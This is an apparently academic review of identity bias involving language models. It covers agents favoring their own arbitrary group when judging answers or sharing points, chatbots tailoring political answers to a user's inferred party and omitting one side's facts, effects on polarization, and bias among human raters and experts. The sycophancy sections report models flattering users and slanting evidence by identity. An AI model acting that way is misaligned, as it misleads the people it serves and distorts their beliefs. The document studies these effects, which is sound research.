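The size of the effect in the main test is easy to misread, because an agent that defers to anyone has to choose between two peers. Suppose an agent is so unsure that it would adopt any single peer's answer on 50 questions out of 100. It shows no favoritism when tested with one peer at a time. But when two peers disagree, it can follow only one of them, and if it always sides with the similar peer, its favoritism is 50 points.

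Breaking ties this way can even be rational. If the agent thinks the similar peer is 51% likely to be the more reliable of the two and has no other evidence, it will be right most often if it always follows that peer. A large gap therefore doesn't imply that the agent gives the two answers very different likelihood ratios.

Lei and colleagues ran a version with one peer and found much smaller differences. Across six sets of questions and three models, agents adopted a wrong answer 2 to 12 percentage points more often when it came from a similar peer than when it came from a dissimilar one. On the reasoning puzzles, Qwen3-8B adopted the similar peer's answer 74.5% of the time and the dissimilar peer's 71.5%, a gap of 3 points. With two peers, its gap on the same kind of puzzle ranged from 7.7 to 48.5 points. The single-peer figures average over all degrees of similarity, which explains some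 of the difference, but even the smallest two-peer gap was more than twice the single-peer gap.

The single-peer version better measures how similarity affects a claim's credibility. By that measure, the bias is real but fairly small, and Qwen3-8B's main weakness was that it accepted claims from almost anyone.

Lei and colleagues found that, across 57 school and university subjects, GPT-4o showed more favoritism in those where it was less accurate without peers (a correlation of −0.704). They suggest that agents fall back on identity when a problem is hard. That may be true, but the way favoritism is measured makes some correlation of this kind likely anyway. An agent that knows the answer will reject both wrong answers, so both adoption rates, and the difference between them, will be close to zero. Favoritism can therefore show up only where the agent is unsure.

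Lei and colleagues write that they counted only questions the agent had first answered correctly, which would limit this problem, but their single-peer figures can't all have been calculated that way. On the hardest set of questions, GPT-4o adopted a similar peer's wrong answer 70% of the time, yet its error rate rose by only 13 points, so it must already have been wrong about many of those questions. In some of the cases where it seemed to give up a correct answer to agree with a similar peer, it was therefore probably unsure of the answer and relying on the peer's.

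### Peers labeled Blue and Green

When a group label carries no information, a model has little reason to think members of its own group are more reliable. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, told models they belonged to Group Blue and showed them a question that seven other participants had all answered wrongly. The seven were labeled either Group Blue or Group Green. The researchers used only questions the model had answered correctly on its own and counted how often it switched to the group's wrong answer.

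The test covered 12 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, released in 2024 and 2025. It also included two distinctions with some meaning: whether the other participants belonged to the same model family, and whether they were AI assistants or humans. Without any labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time.

| Label | Participants from the model's group | Participants from the other group |
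|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Same or different model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |

The meaningless colors produced the widest gap, about 12 points, and swapping them gave almost the same results. Most of the gap came from models ignoring the out-group. A wrong answer from the in-group was only slightly more persuasive than one with no label. Group labels seem to affect people more strongly. In a 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues cite, people went along with an obviously wrong answer 32% of the time without group labels, 58% when it came from their own group and 8% when it came from another.

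A color probably isn't a sign of reliability, so this is better evidence of favoritism than the experiment with personas. The models may still have treated the labels as a hint to distrust the other participants, because people usually have a reason for mentioning that someone belongs to a different group.

The majority was also always wrong, so ignoring the out-group made the models more accurate. But the labels could also do harm. When six members of the model's own group gave a wrong answer and one member of the other group gave the right one, the models adopted the wrong answer 21.4% of the time. That was more often than when all seven participants were from the model's own group and wrong, apparently because the correct answer came from the other group.

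Soffer and colleagues also described some participants as "safety-aligned", a credential the model could not check. Without group labels, models adopted wrong answers from participants with the credential 19.6% of the time, and from those without it 6.2% of the time. When the model was also described as having or lacking the credential, so that the credential divided participants into groups, it again favored its own group. The models therefore responded to both apparent credibility and group membership, and neither effect fully explained the other.

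Most of the bias disappeared when the researchers asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering. The models then adopted wrong answers from Group Blue 8.0% of the time and from Group Green 4.8% of the time, compared with 6.7% without labels. In Kunda's account, a directional goal biases people's search for reasons, so more reasoning gives the bias more opportunity to operate. Here reasoning reduced the bias, which suggests the models were relying on a shortcut rather than defending a group. Soffer and colleagues likewise think models probably learned the habit from text in which people trust insiders and doubt outsiders.

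### Sharing points between arbitrary groups

The point-sharing task is the closest to Tajfel's minimal-group experiments and, like them, requires no judgment about facts. Researchers have run it on much newer models.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in small societies. In the main version, a society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Circle and Square. Over ten rounds, each agent repeatedly divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and could see a log of the allocations it had been involved in. Chen then gave each agent a series of single decisions, changing one thing at a time, such as whether the agent could see the group labels or the log. Chen measured favoritism as the points an agent gave the in-group member minus the points it gave the out-group member.

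In earlier studies of models, as in Tajfel's experiments, whoever divided the points could not keep any. Chen compared that version with one in which agents could keep points for themselves. When agents could not keep points, showing the group labels to those with no log raised favoritism on GPT-5.6 Terra by 9.57 points out of a possible 10. When they could keep points, the labels raised it by only 2.25. The effect shrank on all twelve OpenAI models that had shown a substantial one.

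Some of that fall is arithmetic, since an agent that keeps four points has only six left to divide. In one test on GPT-4.1 mini, agents kept about four points and the label effect was about 2.6. Chen describes these agents as dividing the rest almost evenly, but a difference of 2.6 out of six is closer to a split of 4.3 to 1.7, so the label still mattered, though less than before. More than half of this model's allocations gave all ten points to one side when it could keep nothing, and none did when it could keep points. Deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" reduced these one-sided splits to a quarter of all allocations. This supports Chen's suggestion that a choice between two groups with nothing at stake for the model prompts it to act out membership in one of them.

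Seeing what other agents had done had a larger effect. When giving points meant keeping fewer, the ten rounds of history raised favoritism on GPT-5.6 Terra by a further 7.75 points, so that it gave everything to its own group. On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, history added between about 3.5 and 8 points. The effect extended to strangers who had a familiar group label but had taken no part in the earlier rounds. Agents with a history also kept fewer points for themselves, which again made a larger difference between groups possible.

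To find out what in the history was responsible, Chen replaced the real log with three invented ones. In one, each group favored itself; in another, everyone divided the points equally; and in the third, the agent's own group favored the other group. The last three columns of the table show seven of the models' favoritism after each invented history, in the version where agents could keep points. Chen hid the group labels in these tests, but agents could still recognize the candidates by name.

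| Model | Label effect, giving is free | Label effect, giving has a cost | Groups favored themselves | Everyone shared equally | Own group favored the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 8.23 | 1.18 | −8.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 |
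| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

All 18 models favored the out-group after seeing their own group do so. An agent with a built-in loyalty to its group should have resisted doing this, and an agent repeating what psychology textbooks say about minimal groups would have favored its own group anyway. Chen concludes that agents conform to the behavior they have observed.

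Some of this favoritism may be repayment, because in a history where each group favors itself, the agent's own group has also been generous to the agent. Chen tested this by inventing a history in which the groups favored themselves, but one in-group member had been stingy to the agent and one out-group member had been generous. Choosing between those two, the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, and the four smallest gave more to the stingy insider. The stronger models can evidently track how an individual has behaved and give that more weight than group membership. Repayment doesn't easily explain why agents also favored strangers who shared their label, since those strangers had never given them anything.

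GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 are the newest of the 18 models. When they played the ten rounds, they divided points almost evenly, with or without a cost. Astra split them five and five in 590 of 592 replies. But Astra and Sonnet 5.5 strongly favored their own group after seeing an invented history in which groups favored themselves. They seem to have stayed fair in the ten rounds because they began by sharing equally and so saw only equal sharing. They might behave differently in a society with more partisan agents. Opus 5.5 barely followed a history of in-group favoritism but did follow one of generosity to the other group, so it may have some resistance to favoring its own.

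Agents also showed little lasting attachment to a label. Chen wrote continuations in which an agent had moved to a different group and then had to divide points between two strangers, one with its old label and one with its new label. The agent favored the stranger with the new label on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models.

The sizes of these effects depend on wording. Putting the instructions into plain prose eliminated the history effect in GPT-4.1 mini, but the effect persisted in the nine stronger OpenAI models under every wording Chen tried. Chen ran only some of the tests on the Claude models and did not include the most capable Claude model.

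Refusals can also distort this kind of experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, on a minimal-group task. In one condition, the model refused to divide anything 23.8% of the time without a persona but only about 2% of the time with one. Its remaining answers showed modest favoritism. If a model refuses mainly when it has no persona, the answers it does give may not represent how it would have behaved had it not refused.

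No experiment described here tested the same models on both accepting answers and sharing points. Soffer and colleagues used older models for the first task, and Chen used mostly newer ones for the second. A model that gives Circle and Square five points each may still find Circle's answers more convincing, and a model that gives every point to its own group may still judge both groups' evidence fairly.

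### Humans as the out-group

If a label is enough to divide agents, they might also favor other AI agents over people. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents shared points and favored their own group over another group of agents. The bias vanished when the researchers described the other group as human, but it could return when the agents were unsure whether that was true. The agents could not keep any points, so Chen's objection to free giving applies here as well. The models that Soffer and colleagues tested were more easily swayed by AI participants than by unlabeled ones, although they did not significantly discount human answers. When a single human gave the right answer against an AI majority, the models sided with the majority more often than when no human answered.

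## Answers that change with the user's identity

Suppose Dana and Carl each ask the same chatbot whether the minimum-wage increase hurt workers. The chatbot has no persona, so it has no group of its own to defend. It may still give each of them an answer that suits their party. This is sycophancy prompted by the user's identity, and it takes three steps:

1. The model learns or infers which group the user belongs to.
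2. It predicts what people in that group think about the minimum wage.
3. It moves its answer toward that opinion.

If Dana has already said what she thinks, the model can skip the first two steps. If she hasn't, the model may predict a view that is common in her party but that she doesn't hold.

### How a model learns who is asking

MIT researchers who studied chatbots during the 2024 US election found that explicit statements of identity, such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic", tended to sway the answers to varying degrees, according to Fortune (2025).

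Chatbots can also use details from earlier conversations, as ChatGPT does with its memory feature. Gummadi, Holz and colleagues analyzed 2,050 memory entries from 80 users. They call these stored details an "Algorithmic Self-portrait" and note that outsiders can't see how ChatGPT creates it. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) adds that models fill in such portraits with guesses, which often follow stereotypes, and that users may not know this.

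Language models can often guess a user's politics somewhat accurately from past conversations. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 US college students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending it an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave each student's history to two models and asked them to guess the student's politics. GPT-4.1 mini gave a somewhat accurate description for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. The models also explained one possible government policy on each of ten political topics, with and without the history. Students rated each explanation on a four-point scale for how closely it matched their own views.

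Having the history made no significant difference by itself. But when a model guessed a student's politics accurately, its explanations were about 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to the student's views than when it did not. One would expect this if the third step depends on the first two. However, the students whose politics were easy to guess may have been those who had told the chatbot their opinions, in which case the models didn't need to infer those opinions from the students' political group.

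The third step could come from training on users' ratings. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) describes an exploratory experiment in which models trained on partisan feedback could learn to answer according to a cue about the user's party. After training, Mistral-7B gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24% of new questions, while a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did so on only 3–4%. The researchers trained each model only once, so the difference between the models may be partly due to chance.

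### Labels and stated opinions

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues tested whether models respond differently to who the user is and to what the user says. They wrote 450 policy dilemmas with GPT-4.1's help and paired each with a short news item containing facts for both sides. In one item, a city raises its minimum wage. Low-wage workers' hourly earnings rise by 20%, but 12% of small businesses report moving to nearby areas with lower minimums.

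Thirteen models commented on each item under four conditions: no information about the user, a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion with no sign of the writer's identity, or both a description and an opinion. The descriptions covered nine groups that the Pew Research Center identified among Americans in 2021, from the "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Three AI judges scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The researchers averaged the three scores and subtracted the score the same model received when it had no information about the user.

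All 13 models moved toward the side that the label suggested, even though the user had expressed no opinion. The table shows the gap between each model's answers to conservatives and its answers to progressives. For example, a model that moved 3 points right for conservatives and 2 points left for progressives would have a gap of 5.

| Model | Gap from labels | Gap from stated opinions |
|---|---|---|
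| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi K2.5 followed labels more than the other two models, but it moved away from stated opinions, perhaps because it answered a one-sided argument by giving the other side. GLM-4.7 also followed labels closely, with a gap of 14.4, and was among the models least affected by opinions. Across all 13 models, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.76, so the models that moved most with labels tended to move least with opinions. Thirteen models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result shows that a test using only stated opinions could rate a model as resistant to sycophancy even if it responds strongly to labels.

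Each label was a whole paragraph, so it put more pressure on the models than the word "label" suggests. The one for Faith and Flag Conservatives mentioned their strong support for Donald Trump and their preference for military strength over diplomacy. The model therefore already had several of the group's opinions and had to predict only the rest. The instructions also told the model that it was writing for a user with this background, which could be read as a request to tailor the answer. A chatbot with only a few facts about a user in its memory has much less information to work with.

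The descriptions appeared in the model's general instructions and the opinions in the user's message, so models may have differed in how much weight they gave each. Fu and colleagues checked this by swapping the positions for two models on 30 items. The effects remained, but the check was too small to show that the ranking of models would stay the same.

When a model received both a label and an opinion, the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. The average shift was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, whereas the separate shifts added up to between 6.6 and 10.5. A label and an opinion that point in opposite directions should partly cancel, which would explain some of the shortfall, but the combined shift was also smaller than the sum when they agreed. If a model uses the label to infer the user's opinion, a stated opinion should replace that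 inference, not add to it.

Some models' answers seemed to depend more on the user's group label than on the opinion the user expressed. When a user from the "Committed Conservatives" group expressed a left-leaning opinion, the answers from Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120B still moved almost 7 points to the right. This would be a strange kind of flattery, since it contradicts what the user just said. But the opinions in this condition may not have been as contrary as the researchers intended. GPT-4.1 wrote each one in the voice of the user's group, and one published example, supposedly a right-leaning argument from a left-wing voter, ends by calling for paid leave to be a right. The judges also agreed least in this condition.

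### What an assigned persona changed

Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on five of the models after giving them a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. The persona changed a model's starting position but barely changed how far the user's identity shifted it. Suppose a model without a persona scores −1 when it knows nothing about the user and +3 for a conservative user, a shift of 4 points. With a conservative persona, it might score +3 and about +7 in the same two cases, again a shift of about 4.

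In the experiment, the choice of persona accounted for 11% to 25% of the variation in the models' scores, but whether a model had a persona at all accounted for at most 1.3% of the variation in the size of the shifts. So a developer who assigns a model a centrist persona may get more centrist answers on average, but they will probably still lean toward the user.

On average, these models changed their answers about as much with a persona as without one. If a persona gave a model an identity to protect, the model would presumably give less ground to an opponent, as a committed partisan would compared with someone who has no side. The result looks more like playing both the character and the agreeable assistant than like defending a group.

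### A field audit of ChatGPT

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project, a group at Princeton University, tested ChatGPT's answers in people's own accounts, where users don't introduce themselves with a paragraph from a polling organization. In the last four days before the US midterm elections of November 2026, 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine installed a browser extension that sent election questions from their accounts. The questions were about Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

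The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored each answer from −3 (favoring Democrats) to +3 (favoring Republicans) without knowing which answers used memory. The repeats were necessary because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. If answers with and without memory differed by 0.8 points on average, but two answers in the same setting differed by 0.7, only 0.1 would be due to memory.

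The actual effect was about that size. Turning memory on changed the slant of an answer by 0.12 standard deviations beyond the usual variation, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers moved toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. The judges found that only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote recommended a candidate outright, and both used memory. The project found no substantial differences in tone or sources, so it attributes the change mainly to what the answers emphasized.

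Two of the project's published examples show much larger shifts than the average. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer scored 0 with memory off and −3 with it on, and the −3 answer recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about the price of prescription drugs got an answer scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. In the Ohio case, memory moved the answer toward the user's party, but the judges rated it as more balanced, so a shift toward the user's party does not always make an answer more biased.

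This is the most realistic evidence that a chatbot's political answers depend on who is asking, and it suggests that the average effect is small, though it could still be large for a few people. The results are preliminary and come from 160 people using one company's product over four days. Even with memory off, a model often has access to a user's full name and approximate location, so the comparison would miss any adaptation to those. It also can't show that ChatGPT was responding to the user's party. If a user had often asked about hospital bills, ChatGPT might have focused on health care, which could favor one party's candidate even if it hadn't inferred the user's politics.

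### The line between adapting an answer and distorting it

Adapting an answer to the user is often helpful. Suppose a chatbot remembers that Carl manages a restaurant. When he asks about the minimum-wage study, it begins with the hours result, uses restaurant shifts as an example and mentions that the survey covered only 400 people. Dana teaches economics, so her answer is more technical and begins with the job comparison, but it also mentions the survey's small size. The tone and emphasis differ, but both users learn the same facts and how much to trust each result.

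If the chatbot tells Carl that the survey is solid evidence and tells Dana that it is too small to take seriously, it has distorted at least one answer. The survey is equally reliable whether a Republican or a Democrat reads it. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio should not depend on who is asking.

Good advice depends on what the person wants, so two voters with different values might reasonably get different recommendations from the same facts. Tailoring advice is harder to defend when the chatbot guesses a voter's values from their party without saying so.

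Omission is the difficult case because a chatbot could tell Carl only about the hours and Dana only about the jobs without saying anything false. The judges in Fu and colleagues' experiment looked for this and found that 9% of answers left out one side's facts or arguments when the model was told nothing about the user. The figure was 20% when the model was given a label, 28% with an opinion and 39% with both. So at least some of the changes in the models' answers went beyond tone. The Princeton audit found changes in emphasis but did not establish whether users understood the facts differently as a result.

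Researchers could find out by showing both versions of an answer to people who know nothing about the subject and asking them how likely it is that the policy eliminated jobs. If the two versions produce different estimates, the change in emphasis has altered the weight of the evidence. A simpler method is to ask questions whose correct answers can't depend on the user. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) did this outside politics, giving 15 models a test of emotional understanding and counting how often their answers changed after the models received a user's profile. Any such change in a correct answer is a distortion, even if the user would have preferred it.

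### Whether such answers make users more partisan

People who talk to a chatbot that shares their politics might become more extreme without reasoning in a more partisan way. Suppose there are ten equally strong findings about the minimum wage, five on each side. Each favorable finding has a likelihood ratio of 2, and each unfavorable one has a ratio of one half. Someone who starts at even odds and reads all ten should end at even odds. Dana and Carl also start at even odds, but a chatbot shows Dana only three favorable findings and Carl only three unfavorable ones. Her odds rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%, and his probability falls to 11%.

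Both users applied Bayes' rule correctly to what they saw. Their only mistake was to assume that the chatbot had chosen the findings without regard to their party. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) develops the concern that agreeable answers can make people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 measured attitudes, choices and feelings about the parties, so they can't show that a chatbot strengthened identity-protective cognition itself. To show that, researchers would need to test how people interpret new evidence after using the chatbot, for example by giving them a study with its results randomly reversed.

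Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with chatbots that agreed with people made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable but did not cause that change. This fits the example of Dana and the three findings, in which the effect comes from how evidence is selected. People also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so they may not have known to correct for the selection.

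These chatbots were more agreeable or more disagreeable than the ones people normally use. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment had 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, such as how much money to share with a stranger or whether to support a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before choosing.

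The chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Yet the conversations brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, compared with people who had no conversation. Of 249 researchers surveyed beforehand, 82% predicted that the chatbot would push people apart. A version instructed to be even more sycophantic brought people together less, but it didn't push them significantly further apart than having no conversation.

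Both studies suggest that a chatbot's agreeableness makes people more extreme than they would otherwise be, but that the useful information in an ordinary chatbot's answer can outweigh this effect. When the decision had a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate. But most of the 30 decisions had nothing to do with political party, and someone unsure how much to share with a stranger may be more open to a new consideration than someone defending a party's position on guns.

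People may like a chatbot that mostly agrees with them but dislike one that is too sycophantic. This could explain why the two studies seem to conflict about what users want. Rathje and colleagues' participants preferred agreeable chatbots to ones that challenged them, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one.

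Chatbots with a political slant can also move people against their own party. University of Washington researchers asked Democrats and Republicans to make political decisions with the help of ChatGPT. Compared with people who used an unmodified version, members of both parties leaned toward the slant of the biased version they used. But *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, suggests that moderates are easier to persuade and that some people with more extreme views hold to their reasons more firmly when the chatbot disagrees. That pattern comes from the researchers' reading of the conversations, so it is best treated as a hypothesis.

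In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss a political issue with a chatbot that spoke as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. Compared with people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion, those whose chatbot agreed with them but spoke as a member of the other party felt warmer toward that party. The gap between their feelings about the two parties was smaller by about 5 points, or 11% of its original size. People whose chatbot spoke as a member of their own party but disagreed with them felt cooler toward their party, and their gap was about 3 points smaller.

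The conversations did not noticeably change people's own positions on the issue. People became no more extreme when their own party's chatbot agreed with them than when it argued with them. However, the experiment had no group without a conversation, so it can't show whether all four kinds of chatbot shifted people's views by a similar amount. When the researchers surveyed participants again at least four weeks later, the only remaining difference between the groups was that people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still thought their party was further from their own view.

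## Whether the people and models that evaluate AI are biased by identity

Someone has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is slanted. The Princeton audit relied on two AI judges, which are language models that score texts, while other studies and companies rely on ordinary users, paid raters or specialists. Suppose Dana and Carl read the same chatbot summary of the minimum-wage study, and Dana calls it fair while Carl says it favors the Democrats. One of them may be defending a party, or they may just disagree about where the middle is. If evaluators do defend their groups, measurements of bias in models partly reflect the evaluators' own bias, and developers who train models on those judgments may pass it on.

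### Ordinary users

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer had more than 10,000 Americans rate the political slant of chatbots' answers. The researchers asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and the death penalty. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), participants compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them, and made 180,126 judgments in total.

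On 18 of the 30 questions, participants judged nearly all the models' answers to be left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in the models of seven, although Republicans thought the slant was stronger. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. xAI's models came second, even though the company's founder, Elon Musk, is a prominent critic of "woke" AI. Participants might have rated xAI's answers differently if they had known the answers came from Musk's company.

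Comparing ratings by party helps separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the rater. Suppose Democrats place an answer 1 point to the left of neutral on average, and Republicans place it 3 points to the left. Both groups read the same words, so the 2-point gap must come from the raters. But party loyalty doesn't easily explain why both groups put the answer on the left, because if people only noticed bias against their own side, Democrats would have said it leaned right. The agreement between the parties is good evidence that something in the text sounds left-wing to Americans. It doesn't show how large the slant is, because one party may exaggerate it more than the other overlooks it.

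The gap between the parties could also arise without motivated reasoning. Republicans may place the political center further to the right than Democrats do, and so find more answers to the left of it. They may also notice different omissions. For example, an answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba recommended abolishing the death penalty because it gives people no second chance, but did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Someone who has often heard those arguments is more likely to notice that they are missing. Researchers could test for motivated reasoning by writing a matching answer that recommends keeping the death penalty and leaves out just as much, then checking whether members of each party judge both answers equally strictly.

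Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later run covering the major models released by late summer 2025. Republicans again saw more left slant than Democrats or independents did, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five models for which the essay gives a breakdown by party. Republicans rated the quality of Republican-slanted answers higher than other participants did, and Democrats did the same for Democratic-slanted answers, but all three groups rated answers without a slant highest.

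Hall takes this as a sign that Americans do not want a chatbot that echoes their politics. That may be too optimistic, because the participants themselves decided which answers were slanted, and people may be less likely to call an answer biased if they like it. Rathje and colleagues similarly found that people considered chatbots that agreed with them unbiased. The preference for neutral answers could therefore partly reflect a preference for answers that seemed neutral because participants agreed with them.

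Ratings of slant also can't show whether an answer is accurate. Hall and his coauthors mostly chose questions that depend on values, and Hall acknowledges that people may see bias in a correct answer to a factual question. If a chatbot correctly told Carl that the minimum-wage study's job comparison was sound, he could still rate the answer as slanted. The researchers plan to test questions with clear factual answers, where a rating of slant could reveal an error by the rater.

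### Paid raters

Developers also pay people to label text, for example as toxic or harmless, and then train models to reproduce the labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked people with varied backgrounds and politics to rate the toxicity of online posts. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic.

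The two results point in opposite directions, so these raters were not simply more tolerant or stricter than the others. But the study reports correlations, which do not establish a motive. A rater who seldom hears African American English may mistake a friendly remark for a rude one without wanting to defend any group. Raters may also disagree about what "toxic" means. Someone who uses it for swearing will label posts differently from someone who uses it for contempt toward a group, even if both understand each post the same way.

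Whatever its cause, the disagreement affects the labels. Suppose 80% of one group of raters would call a post toxic, compared with 30% of another group. If the first group makes up 70% of the workforce, about 65% of all raters will call the post toxic, and so will the majority label. If the first group makes up only 30%, the figure falls to 45% and the majority label changes to non-toxic. Training a model on only the majority label gives it no information about the disagreement or about how a different workforce would have changed the label.

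The experiment with partisan feedback on Mistral-7B suggests that ratings can pass raters' political differences on to a model. But it is hard to tell how much of a model's slant comes from raters' identities, because reward models trained only on data about truthfulness also leaned left.

### Whether expertise protects against bias

AI companies and governments also rely on specialists, such as the researchers who test whether a model is dangerous. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Scientists & identity-protective cognition?*, Kahan asked whether scientists are immune to identity-protective cognition and found plausible arguments on both sides. Scientists have cultural identities like everyone else, and they are unusually good at the deliberate reasoning that, in Kahan's view, helps people defend their group, so they might be more biased than the public. But the studies behind that view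 included too few scientists to show whether they are more or less biased than the public. Scientists' professional judgment, the habits of mind they develop through training and experience in their field, may protect them from this bias.

The later experiments on numeracy weaken the argument that scientists should be worse, but they give no reason to think that scientists are immune.

Kahan considered the direct evidence inconclusive. In surveys, scientists' positions on disputed risks correlate with their politics, but much less strongly than in the general public. Only one of the surveys he cites covered facts in the scientists' own fields, where professional judgment should help most.

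Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested the idea on the legal profession in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*. They asked 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to decide two legal problems as a judge would.

In one problem, a law prohibited leaving "junk" or "debris" in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 large, reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people entering the United States illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers building a border fence who meant to drink the water themselves. In the other problem, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family-planning center and claimed not to know this was illegal. In one version the center provided information about abortion,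 and in the other it counseled women on alternatives to abortion.

Neither law's meaning depended on who the defendants were or what the center did, so participants whose interpretation did depend on these details were probably favoring the side they sympathized with. Prior belief is a less likely explanation here than in the death-penalty experiment, because a belief about immigration gives no reason to think that a water container is junk.

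Decisions by members of the public varied with their cultural values, as the researchers had predicted. Law students were only modestly less biased than the public. Judges' and lawyers' decisions did not vary with their values. For example, lawyers with egalitarian and individualist values would presumably have had more sympathy for the center that provided information about abortion, but 88% of them found that the officer who tipped it off had broken the law, compared with 83% of lawyers with the opposite values.

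The same judges and lawyers did disagree along cultural lines about risks such as climate change and the legalization of marijuana, so their resistance to bias apparently extended only to legal problems. Kahan and colleagues explain this by pattern recognition. Strong chess players recognize promising positions because they have seen thousands of similar ones, and experienced lawyers recognize which facts matter to a case in much the same way. That skill doesn't help them judge the risks of marijuana. Lawyers resisted bias as well as judges did, so the cause is probably not the habit of neutrality that comes with being a judge.

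The study can't prove that training was the cause, because the researchers could not assign people to careers. People who stay in the legal profession may already have differed from other law students. Judges may also have realized that a case about a border fence was a test of their impartiality and taken more care than usual. Even so, general fair-mindedness among judges and lawyers would not easily explain the contrast between their legal decisions and their views on risk.

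In AI evaluation, expertise may therefore help only with the kind of judgment an expert has practiced. A machine-learning researcher who has designed hundreds of tests may be good at noticing a flawed one, but that experience doesn't obviously help them judge whether an answer about abortion is politically slanted.

### When a claim defines a profession

Experts may be biased even in their own field if a claim has become a sign of group membership there. Kahan gives the example of a 1993 experiment by Koehler, in which scientists active in defending or debunking parapsychology, the study of supposed powers such as extrasensory perception, reviewed the methods of an invented study. Half read a version that found evidence of extrasensory perception, and half read a version that did not. The scientists rated the methods more favorably when the result agreed with their own position, and the effect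 was substantially stronger among the skeptics.

Researchers usually read this experiment as a demonstration of confirmation bias. A skeptic who thinks that extrasensory perception would contradict most of physics has a reason to suspect a hidden flaw in any study that finds it, which could also explain why the skeptics reacted more strongly. Kahan accepts that the experiment varied whether the findings fit participants' prior beliefs, but points out that these beliefs were central to membership in two opposing groups and that participants had spent much of their time promoting them. Because beliefs and group membership went together, the experiment can't separate confirmation bias from identity-driven reasoning. Studies of party supporters often have the same problem.

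None of these experiments tested AI researchers, but some AI researchers may be in a similar position to the participants. A person who has built a career on warning that advanced AI is dangerous, or on dismissing such warnings, has a reputation and colleagues tied to one answer. A study could show such people versions of the same safety test with opposite results and ask them to rate its methods, but this would again fail to separate the effect of loyalty from that of prior belief.

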